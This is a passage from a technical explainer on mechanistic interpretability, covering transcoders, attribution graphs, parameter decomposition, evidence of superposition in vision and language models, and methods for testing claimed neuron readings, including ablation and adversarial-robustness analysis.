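to the pre-activation of latent j. The product in brackets is a feature-level weight between two latents and doesn't depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity. According to Shi and colleagues, a later study of Gemma 2 2B found transcoders worse in all six layers that it compared.

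The formula only partly explains why a latent fires, because it leaves out the threshold and any contributions that pass through attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues, one transcoder latent fires strongly on newline characters in repeated blocks of program code, although its weight from the newline token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace characters.

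The position weights are misleading because information about position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. The remaining input comes from attention and carries information about the surrounding code. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input, but because of the negative weights, other whitespace needs much more of it to activate the latent. Looking only for large positive weights would miss this inhibition.

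Attribution graphs combine such contributions for one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. The graph shows how active latents contribute to each other and to the output. The method keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, so the graph doesn't show how those patterns arose.

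According to Olah and colleagues, the main reason for this approach was to avoid interference weights. A weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing, so it drops out of the graph, but interference from active features remains. For a photograph of a cat with a car, a graph of the uninhibited cat neuron would show contributions of 2 from the cat and 1 from the car. For a photograph of a car alone, the neuron would be inactive and so absent from the graph. Adler and colleagues also object that such a circuit shows which features affected others on one input, but not how features depend on each other across all inputs or which function the network computes.

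The graph includes the transcoder's errors as separate error nodes, which supply whatever the latents fail to reproduce. The replacement therefore always gives the original model's output on the prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the explanation is complete. A better measure of completeness is the share of influence between input and output that passes through latents and no error nodes. Shi and colleagues report a share of 61 per cent for a cross-layer transcoder with ten million latents and 37 per cent for separate transcoders of the same total size.

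Part of the improvement comes from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If every step had the same chance of avoiding an error node, that chance would be about 81 per cent for the cross-layer transcoder and 76 per cent for the separate ones, a much smaller gap than between the totals. In a related study of the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

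### When a transcoder takes a different route

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input exactly, using the two neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost the same neurons. Olah then made one input, with its first three values at 1 and the rest at 0, appear in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder also learned a latent that detected this input as a whole and produced the entire output for it.

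The sparsity penalty explains why. The original method needs three active latents for the repeated input, and the new one needs only one. The new latent has roughly the form

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and writes its value to all three outputs. (The numbers here are chosen for simplicity.) For the repeated input, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If the first value drops to 0.5, the correct outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, but this latent on its own gives 0.5 for all three. Someone who read the circuit from the transcoder would conclude that the network detects a conjunction of three features, when in fact each of its neurons reads a single feature.

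Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's sensitivities as well as its outputs. In the original network, a small change in x₁ affects only the first output, but with the new latent it affects all three. Penalizing this difference removed the false latent in the toy example, although some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models. When a feature uses several polysemantic neurons, the layer also becomes slightly sensitive to other features that those neurons represent, and a transcoder that matched these sensitivities would copy the interference.

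Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a small hand-built network with two layers. The first layer detects whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ. The second layer combines these results and fires only if both pairs differ. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs for all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer latents. Instead, four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the four inputs in which both pairs differ and wrote the final output directly.

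Such a circuit hides the fact that the second-layer neuron reads features computed by the first layer, which the analysis should reveal. The training objective favours this shortcut because each additional active latent increases the penalty, while letting an active latent write to another layer adds almost nothing to it. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, where separate and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to quite different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so the comparison can't show which explanation is wrong.

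### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition looks for structure in the weights themselves. It writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the activations by one reading direction v and writes the result along one output direction u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a component as having a gate between reading and writing that shows whether the component matters on the current input.

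For a single neuron, the sum expresses its incoming weights as a combination of reading directions, each multiplied by how strongly its component writes to the neuron. These directions are readouts, unlike the directions in an SAE, which estimate the pattern that a feature produces. Calculating the neuron's feature-level weight for a feature still requires multiplying the readouts by that feature's direction.

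Adler and colleagues propose a related approach, which treats each weight matrix in a deep network as the product of two others. One turns the previous layer's codewords into separate features, and the other assigns each feature to the codewords that the next layer needs. Multiplying the two matrices always gives a sum of the form above, with the readouts as v and the codewords as u. They have so far applied the idea only to small networks, but it doesn't require training an additional network.

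In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposition of a network's weights into components. For each input, their method marks the components that matter and removes others, completely or in part. The network then runs on the remaining weights with its original nonlinearities, and its output should stay the same. The method searches for the removals that disrupt the output most, which makes it harder to mark a necessary component as unimportant by mistake. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this describes the network's actual computation better than a transcoder does, because a transcoder replaces the original layers with functions of a different form.

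Shi and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting about 28 million of these into 38,912 components. They report that only about 6,500 to 7,000 components were ever in use, and that this number hardly changed when they allowed half or four times as many components. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew with the number available. The stable count suggests that the method is less likely than transcoders to split one mechanism into many just because more components are available. In attention layers, components often spanned several attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer. One pair, for example, detected "it" together with certain forms of verbs such as "be".

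After 320 steps of searching, Bushnaq and colleagues could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output. Some components that the method leaves out of an explanation may therefore contribute to the behaviour.

It is also unclear whether parameter decomposition solves the problem of interference weights. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested the method on a network where the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect the problem to return when researchers trace connections between components in different layers, because the output of one component still reaches the next through a space with too few dimensions.

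Olah and colleagues illustrate a more basic doubt about writing the weights as a sum. In their example, a network must multiply each of two features by 2. If the features form an opposite pair on one unit, as in h = f₁ − f₂, a single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the weights of the two mechanisms would give 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single component here. But when features overlap only partly, their mechanisms may share only part of a weight, and it is less clear how to divide it between them.

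## Evidence from vision and language models

In networks trained on real images or text, researchers can show that a group of polysemantic units carries enough information to identify a feature. Showing that a later neuron uses this information is harder, and most studies have inferred that it does.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

The oldest case is the car detector that led Olah and colleagues to the idea of superposition. It is in mixed4c, a mid-to-late layer of InceptionV1, and its incoming weights are easy to interpret. They are positive for windows at the top of its receptive field and for wheels at the bottom. Its outgoing weights spread the car feature over several units in the next layer, most of which mainly detect dogs.

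These weights show how a feature gets into polysemantic units. The network had a unit for cars alone and then combined that unit's output with other features, which counts against the explanation that the mixing occurs because the network cannot yet tell cars from dogs at this stage.

Olah and colleagues did not show the weights of a later unit that separates cars from dogs again, so the claim that a later layer can do this is a conjecture. They went further with InceptionV1's curve detectors, checking that later units for circles and spirals used them as expected. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand and got similar behaviour. A comparable test for cars would take a later unit that responds to dogs and check that its weights on the mixed units add up for dogs and cancel for cars.

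The published weights are also slightly simplified. Many of the connections that Olah and colleagues analyzed pass through an additional narrow layer. For these connections, they multiplied together the weights before and after that layer, which ignores the ReLU in between.

### Two-word phrases in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for shared neurons in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models receive "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Early layers must therefore combine tokens into phrases, and a language has far more common phrases than a model has neurons.

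The study covered 21 such phrases. For each one, the researchers trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a few neurons, to distinguish the phrase from pairs of tokens that share just one of its words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires for "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

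Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that together identify "social security" in ordinary text, though no single neuron was enough. Each of the three fires for the phrase and mostly doesn't fire for pairs with only one of the two words. Each also fires for other things, sometimes more strongly than for "social security". The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

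Adding the three neurons' activations helps distinguish "social security" from unrelated phrases. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 2, and an unrelated phrase gives one of them 4 and the others 0. On that one neuron, any threshold low enough to detect "social security" also detects the unrelated phrase. The sums are 6 and 4, so a threshold of 5 on the sum detects only "social security". The cat neuron identifies a cat in the same way.

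Phrases suit this method because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token. The four-unit code was exact under the same condition, with one feature present at a time. A phrase is also either present or absent. Gurnee and colleagues expect a gradual property, such as whether a text is in French, to be harder to store in shared neurons because weak evidence for it looks like interference.

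Two further checks support the claim that these neurons share features. First, to address the possibility of a rotated code without superposition, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. The neurons were better at identifying phrases, which suggests that the code is built from individual neurons. Second, their construction for storing many features on two units, described earlier, needs large weights and large negative biases, so they multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias in all seven models. The early layers stood out as the construction predicts, but large weights and biases could have other causes.

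The researchers added the three neurons' activations themselves, so it is still an inference that downstream neurons read the feature this way. To show that the model does the same, they would need to find a later neuron that has positive weights from all three neurons through the residual stream, and check that it stops responding to "social security" when those three are removed.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probes provide little evidence about causes. Probes also can't easily distinguish superposition from composition. Three neurons might jointly identify living female soccer players because one fires for living people, one for women and one for soccer, with no superposition involved. This objection is weaker for "social security", since each of the three neurons in that case responds to the whole phrase.

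The same study contains causal evidence, but for neurons that seem to have a single meaning. Setting one neuron for French text to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. Later layers therefore use that neuron, but depend on it much less in the largest model.

### Looking up athletes

Also in 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain a whole computation of this kind in a study called *Fact Finding*. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football, given the athlete's first and last name.

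The team first reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers (2 to 6), with about 50,000 neurons. The input to these layers is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name. After layer 6, a linear readout can recover the sport. The reduced model named the correct sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of names.

The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons work in parallel and each detects certain full names by itself, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) detects "Michael" together with "Jordan". If so, the five layers should not depend on each other's outputs. The team tested this by cutting the connection between each pair of layers, replacing the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially after cuts to the output of layer 2. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since layer 2 might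 change every name in the same way and later layers might have weights that compensate for that change.

The hypothesis also implies that a neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" should matter equally for everything the model recalls about him. The team tested nine facts, replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its average. Knowing a neuron's effect on one fact did almost nothing to predict its effect on another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances.

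A third test measured where the conjunction arises, using what the team calls the non-linear excess. For any quantity in the network, this is its value for Michael Jordan, minus its values for another Michael and another Jordan, plus its value for someone with neither name. The excess is 0 if the two names contribute separately, 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. The next table shows the excess for two invented ReLU neurons that both detect the full name.

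| Name | Neuron 1, before ReLU | Neuron 1, after | Neuron 2, before ReLU | Neuron 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 computes the AND itself, so all of the excess comes from its own nonlinearity. Neuron 2 receives an AND that earlier neurons have already computed. Among neurons examined in Pythia that directly affect an attention head that later retrieves the sport, the median share of the excess from the neuron's own nonlinearity was only about 23 per cent.

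This is the study's best evidence of downstream reading. It shows that many neurons receive conjunctions computed by earlier layers, but not which earlier neurons supply them or how the weights combine them. The team was wary of relying heavily on a measure built from differences of differences. Setting up the measure also involved many subjective choices, although the result was robust to them.

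The model would need several steps because it receives the first and last names as a sum, so Michael Jordan plus Tim Duncan equals Michael Duncan plus Tim Jordan. A single neuron that fires for both basketball players must therefore also fire for at least one of the mixed names, as with the car and the boat in the four-unit code. The team's second hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique pattern, as a hash function does, and that later layers look up the sport from the pattern.

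Some measurements fit this hypothesis. The outputs of most of the five layers were 60 to 70 per cent of the way from a plain sum of the two names to a pattern with no such structure. But known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones, and the accuracy of a linear probe for the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Neither would happen if the first layers only scrambled names, so the strong form of the hypothesis is false. A weaker form, in which early layers both scramble names and help identify the sport, proved very hard to test.

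The team did find one neuron in layer 5 with an understandable role. It gives a random baseball player a higher activation than a random player of another sport about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so later parts of the model do use it. The neuron partly amplifies information about baseball that is already present. But when the team removed three directions associated with that information from its input weights, it still ranked players correctly 83 per cent of the time, so it also reads something else about the names, which the team did not identify. On Wikipedia text, it also fired for "External" in "External Links" and for "goal" in "goalkeeping".

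The reverse engineering stopped there, after six or seven person-months. The team thought it had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work, and it recommended treating them as a lookup table and studying what later layers do with the results. One reason may be that memorized facts have little structure to discover, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's. Small networks the team trained to memorize arbitrary labels were no easier to understand. The data were also consistent with many explanations, because there were 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons.

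### Circuits made of neurons

After 2023, much of the work on circuits replaced neurons with learned features. The main argument for this, given in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, is that interpretable features typically combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit made of neurons can become too large to study.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the claim that circuits made of neurons have to be large. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, "like" should get a higher score than "likes". They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference between the two scores, kept the largest contributors as the circuit, and set all other MLP neurons to their average activations. The circuit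 is faithful if the difference survives this, and complete if the difference disappears when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, researchers had measured the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the neurons' activations together, instead of the activations themselves. Correcting this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating contributions is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given input. In a SwiGLU neuron, for instance, it holds part of the gate constant and divides the credit equally between the two readings that the neuron multiplies. They used this simplified network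 only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original. With both changes, neuron circuits were as small as circuits made from SAE latents. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the change in the output shows that later parts of the model use these neurons. In another experiment, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping the city to the state. Steering these neurons changed the answer, so the later steps respond to what they carry. But knowing that a set of neurons carries the state doesn't explain how the model looks up the state from the city's name, which is the kind of question the Google DeepMind team could not answer.

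Small circuits don't show that neurons have single meanings either. If a researcher tests the four-unit code only on photographs that contain either a cat or a lamp, unit A alone distinguishes them perfectly, and a circuit with one unit is faithful and complete. That circuit fails on a photograph of a car, which also activates A. Sentences built from a few templates similarly restrict a language model's inputs, so most of a polysemantic neuron's other meanings may never come up. Arora and colleagues partly address the dependence on templates by choosing neurons without using matched pairs of sentences, and they report that their findings hold, but the task is still subject-verb agreement.

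Ordinary training also seems to produce larger neuron circuits than necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained models in which each neuron can read from and write to only a few residual stream channels. They compared one with an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller for the same performance on a set of simple tasks. Small circuits are therefore possible in principle, but the sparse model is not direct evidence of how neurons in ordinary models read polysemantic units.

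### Different meanings at different activation levels

A polysemantic unit would be less ambiguous if each of its meanings had its own range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that this is often partly true. In a Llama model processing news articles, the neurons most important for a topic had fairly separate distributions of activations for different topics. The less important a neuron was, the more its distributions overlapped. In GPT-2, most of seven polysemantic neurons had distinct average activations for 14 classes of text, with limited overlap, though the paper also shows a neuron whose classes overlap completely.

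*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion after grouping the tokens that activate a neuron into categories. The categories overlap across activation levels instead of occupying separate ranges, although tokens at higher levels tend to belong to fewer categories. The Pythia neuron whose strongest examples were mostly "Schönhe" words fits this pattern, so its highest activations are a poor sign of "prime factors".

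Even cleanly separated ranges are hard for one downstream neuron to use. Suppose a unit has an activation x of 1 for cats, 2 for cars and 3 for trees. A ReLU neuron that reads only this unit can fire for everything above a threshold, or everything below one, so it can pick out trees or cats but not cars. Detecting cars takes three neurons and another weighted sum:

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

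The result is 0 for a cat, 1 for a car and 0 for a tree. But if a cat and a car are both present and their activations add, x is 3 and the result is the same as for a tree. A faint tree could also look like a car.

When the activation ranges of two features partly overlap, a downstream neuron makes further errors, especially for rare features. Suppose the activations for each feature follow a normal distribution, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them misclassifies 16 per cent of each. If the feature with the higher activations is 100 times rarer than the other, only 5 per cent of the activations above the threshold belong to it. If the neuron adds nine such units that vary independently, the averages of the sums are six standard deviations apart, and 88 per cent of the sums above the halfway threshold belong to the rarer feature. Differences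 in activation level are therefore most useful when a neuron combines them across several units.

The distributions show that activation levels carry information about meaning, but they don't by themselves establish that later neurons respond differently to different activation ranges. This form of downstream reading is therefore also inferred.

### Neurons or learned features?

The case for working with neurons is that the model itself computes with them. Arora and colleagues point out that an SAE adds an error term, can split or absorb features, and needs extra training for each model. A list of neurons and their weights has none of these problems, and for a narrow task it can be as short as a list of SAE features.

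The argument for learned features is that their descriptions hold across contexts. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, although they trained the SAE only on text. Other latents respond to the same concept in several languages, and changing a latent's activation can change the model's behaviour in a way that matches its description. These latents describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. A downstream MLP neuron reads from this stream, so describing its input at a particular layer requires directions, whether they come from an SAE or from the output weights of earlier neurons.

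A convincing description of a latent is weak evidence that a downstream neuron reads it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computation. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random initial values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

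On current evidence, neurons are enough to locate a computation when the inputs are restricted to one task, and learned features have no clear advantage there. Predicting how a downstream neuron responds to other inputs also requires knowing what else activates the important neurons and whether the downstream neuron's weights cancel that activation. For the "social security" neurons, this would mean knowing which of the many unrelated phrases activate two or three of them, since a later neuron could respond to those phrases as if they were "social security".

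## Testing a claimed reading

The claim that a neuron detects cats from units A and B covers both what the units' activations contain and how the neuron will respond to changes in them. Most tests check only one of these. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, illustrated here with the uninhibited cat neuron, ReLU(A + B − 1).

| Level | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
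| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them | The four units carry some information about cats |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A weighted sum and a threshold detect cats |
| 3. Identification | The estimated feature direction is the true one, apart from sign and scale | A cat adds 1 to A and B and nothing to C and D |
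| 4. Substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction from features preserves the behaviour | The neuron responds the same way to a sum of the six patterns |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway | Adding the cat pattern to A and B makes the neuron fire |
| 6. Faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes that played no part in constructing it | A car and a cup together make the neuron fire without a cat |

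A claim at one level doesn't always imply the claims below it, and it never implies all the claims above it. Take the earlier code in which a cat produces the activations (2, 1) and a car produces (1, 2). A probe with weights (⅔, −⅓) reads cats perfectly, which establishes accessibility. Using the probe to intervene also requires identification, because its weights are not the cat's direction. Adding (⅔, −⅓) to the activations would raise the cat reading by 5/9 but also lower the car reading by 4/9.

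### Readable but unused features

A successful probe doesn't show that any later neuron reads the feature, because a layer can make features readable without being trained to. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows theoretically that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its input features readable.

To see why, draw all the weights from a standard normal distribution and set the biases to zero. For any two features, sort the neurons by whether their weights for the two features have the same sign. If no other feature is active, the average activations in a large layer are:

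| Features present | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so subtracting the second average from the first detects the AND. Other active features shrink this signal and add noise that falls roughly as 1/√d in a layer of d neurons. A third active feature lowers the difference when both features are present to about 0.34, so the readout's correct scale depends on how many features are active.

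Something similar may happen in language models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), linear probes could detect the XOR of two features (whether exactly one is present) even where the model had no obvious reason to compute it. This is more surprising than a readable AND. If two features are cleanly readable, a threshold on the sum of their readings gives their AND, but no threshold on a weighted sum gives their XOR. Some nonlinearity must have combined the features, and a layer that computes a readable AND is enough, because the XOR is a weighted sum of the AND and the two features.

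The model probably doesn't devote separate capacity to each XOR. Twenty features can be combined into more than a million XORs, and each additional feature doubles that number. Marks suggests that XORs might instead be readable as a by-product of other useful computation. According to a comment on the post, this could happen if some neurons respond to both features, because the presence of one then changes how strongly those neurons respond to the other. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* also suggests incidental computation as an explanation, and warns that even a direction that explains 80 per cent of the variance may not matter to the model.

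A random-network control can show how much of a probe's success depends on the network's training. The most informative control for a claimed conjunction is to keep the trained layers below, give the layer in question random weights of the same typical size, and fit the same probe to both versions. Randomizing the whole network is less informative, because it may also destroy the features that make up the conjunction. Newgas's frozen hidden layer, described earlier, was a control of this kind, and its readout followed a pattern similar to the trained network's. If the probe does much better on the trained layer than on the random one, training has made the conjunction easier to read, but testing whether a later neuron reads it requires an intervention.

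### Removing units

The most common intervention is ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average and measures the change in output. If the downstream neuron has a threshold, the effects of separate ablations can sum to more than its whole output. When a cat is present, A and B are both 1, so the neuron's output, ReLU(A + B − 1), is 1. Setting either A or B to zero lowers the output to 0, so the two effects sum to 2.

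The opposite error occurs when either unit alone is enough to produce the output. The combination ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1) computes an OR, so removing one of two active units has no effect. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

| Function | Neither active | Only A | Only B | Both | Sum of single removals from "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
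| average: ½(A + B) | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| OR: ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient, a common shortcut for estimating the effects of ablation, gives the same three sums. Removing the units in both possible orders and averaging each unit's effect corrects the sums, and each unit then gets ½ in all three rows. But this hides the difference between the functions, which is visible only in the four outputs. With two units, all four are easy to measure.

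The replacement value used in an ablation also matters. If each of the six features is equally likely to appear alone, each unit is active half the time, so its average is ½. Suppose a researcher ablates unit C in the inhibited neuron, ReLU(A + B − C − D − 1), by setting it to this average. For a cat alone, the output falls from 1 to ½, even though C was inactive and did not contribute to the original response. Setting C to 0 avoids this false effect but doesn't change the output for any of the six single features, so C looks irrelevant. C matters when a car and a cup are present together, because without its inhibition the neuron responds as if a cat were present.

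### Finding the threshold

Gradients and ablations also fail to show interference that almost makes the neuron fire. If A is 0.95 and B is 0, the pre-activation of ReLU(A + B − 1) is −0.05. The gradient is zero and removing A doesn't change the output, but an additional 0.1 of interference would make the neuron fire.

A single neuron's pre-activation shows how close it is to firing. No single number shows how close the model's output several layers later is to changing, so one has to vary the feature's strength until the output changes. This requires changing all of the feature's units together, in the proportions given by its direction. For example, in the uninhibited neuron, a cat feature of strength t adds t to both A and B, so the output is ReLU(2t − 1), which stays at 0 until t reaches ½ and then rises with a slope of 2.

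Repeating the sweep with another feature present measures interference that has no visible effect by itself. A car of strength 0.6 adds 0.6 to A, which isn't enough to fire the neuron. But with this car present, the neuron fires once 2t + 0.6 exceeds 1, so the cat's threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This drop of 0.3 is half the car's strength, so the car's feature-level weight is half the cat's. A sweep can also test predicted cancellation. In the inhibited neuron, the same car's contributions should cancel, leaving the cat's threshold at 0.5.

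### Moving the pattern

Ablation can show that a neuron depends on certain activity, but not that it detects a particular pattern. Moving activity between units tests this by changing the pattern while keeping the total activity the same. For example, a photograph of a car activates units A and C. Moving C's activation to B produces the cat's pattern, so the cat neuron should fire. Moving it to D produces the tree's pattern, so the cat neuron should not fire. The codeword swap described earlier applied this idea to a trained network, and the strongest output moved to the feature whose codeword received the activations.

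To test a claimed reading in a language model, a researcher can subtract one feature's direction from the activations and add another's. A suitable control adds a random vector of the same magnitude. The change may also reach the neuron by other routes, such as through the layers in between. To support a claim about one pathway, the researcher has to hold activations along those other routes at their original values and check that the neuron still responds. Otherwise, the experiment shows only that the direction matters somewhere in the model.

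Moving a pattern can also create an unnatural activation. If two features never occur together, an edited activation that contains both may make later layers behave in ways they never do on real inputs, so it helps to confirm the result with real inputs that contain the features.

### Testing rare combinations

If the uninhibited cat neuron reads from shared units, it should fire falsely for any two of the car, tree, cup and boat. It should stay silent when one of these four appears with a lamp, even though two features are present then too. If the neuron instead relied on a dedicated cat unit that the researcher had overlooked, it would stay silent for all ten pairs. False firing on the six predicted pairs and silence on the other four would be strong evidence for the claimed reading, because the predictions come from the weights and not from a fit to these inputs.

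Random test data rarely contain such pairs. If each feature is present on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, the six dangerous pairs together occur on about six inputs in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 6 per cent chance of including one, so the researcher has to search for the predicted combinations or construct them.

Li and colleagues show how to find every predicted failure in a layer that computes many conjunctions without checking each pair of features. Their method applies if each neuron adds two feature readings and all neurons share a threshold. At most eight readings determine whether all outputs are correct: the two highest and two lowest among the present features, and the two highest and two lowest among the absent ones. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, the highest reading of a present feature is 1.2 and the highest of an absent one is 0.35. The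 neuron that combines these two features scores 1.55, so it fires even though one of them is absent. If no other neuron's score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, this is the only error in the layer, which may have millions of neurons.

Li and colleagues propose using this method on trained networks but have not yet done so. This would involve estimating a reading direction for each feature, fitting the shared weights and threshold, and comparing the predicted failures with the observed ones. Agreement would support the claim that the layer combines shared readings.

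### Why average error hides these failures

Suppose two features each appear on 1 per cent of inputs, independently. They appear together on one input in 10,000, so a neuron that never fires is right 99.99 per cent of the time as a detector of both. Accuracy is more informative when measured separately for inputs with neither feature, one feature and both.

The problem is worse for a layer that computes all pairs. For almost every pair, neither feature is present, so the score is far below the threshold and the output is almost certainly right. Li and colleagues prove that the average error therefore approaches zero whenever the layer's width grows faster than the number of active features, no matter how many features it stores. This is why most draws in the simulations described earlier could contain a wrong output while the average error was practically zero.

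They recommend reporting how often the entire output is correct and the expected number of errors, calculated from their formulas rather than averaged over a sample. When an output is wrong, it helps to record how many errors it contains and whether they occurred with neither feature, one or both present. Another measure is the slack, which is the smallest distance between any neuron's score and the threshold on a given input. If the slack is often close to zero, failures are likely to appear in a larger test, even if the current test found none.

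### Reliability and robustness

These measures apply to inputs drawn at random. An adversary instead looks for inputs on which the network fails. Li and colleagues distinguish reliability on random inputs from robustness against two such adversaries.

The first adversary knows the feature directions and chooses which features are active. In the earlier layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, ten randomly chosen active features produced interference of about 0.1, far below the threshold of ½. If the adversary instead activates the ten features whose directions overlap most with the one being read, the overlaps average about 0.11. The feature being read then scores about 1.07 even though it is absent, which is more than a present feature normally scores. Activating only the five features with the largest overlaps is enough to exceed the threshold.

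Robustness requires a much wider layer because deliberately chosen overlaps don't cancel. For conjunctions with a midpoint threshold, the width needed to handle every choice of k active features among m stored ones grows as k² log m, compared with k log m for random inputs.

The second adversary changes the activations directly. With ten active features, the activation vector has a length of about 3.2. Adding a vector of length 0.5 along the direction of an absent feature raises that feature's score to the threshold of ½. A vector in a random direction would typically need a length of about 16, five times that of the activation vector, to change the score as much. Testing with random noise can therefore make a neuron look far more robust than it is.

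Real attackers usually control the input, such as an image's pixels, and can affect later layers only through the earlier ones. A successful attack on a trained network doesn't by itself show that superposition made the attack possible.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as the number of features per dimension grew. They hesitated to extend this to real networks because other convincing explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

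Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, varying the features' sparsity to control the amount of superposition. They then searched for the small input change that most increased the error. A ReLU below its threshold has no gradient to guide this search, so they added a little noise before computing the gradient. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

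Adversarial training on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension.

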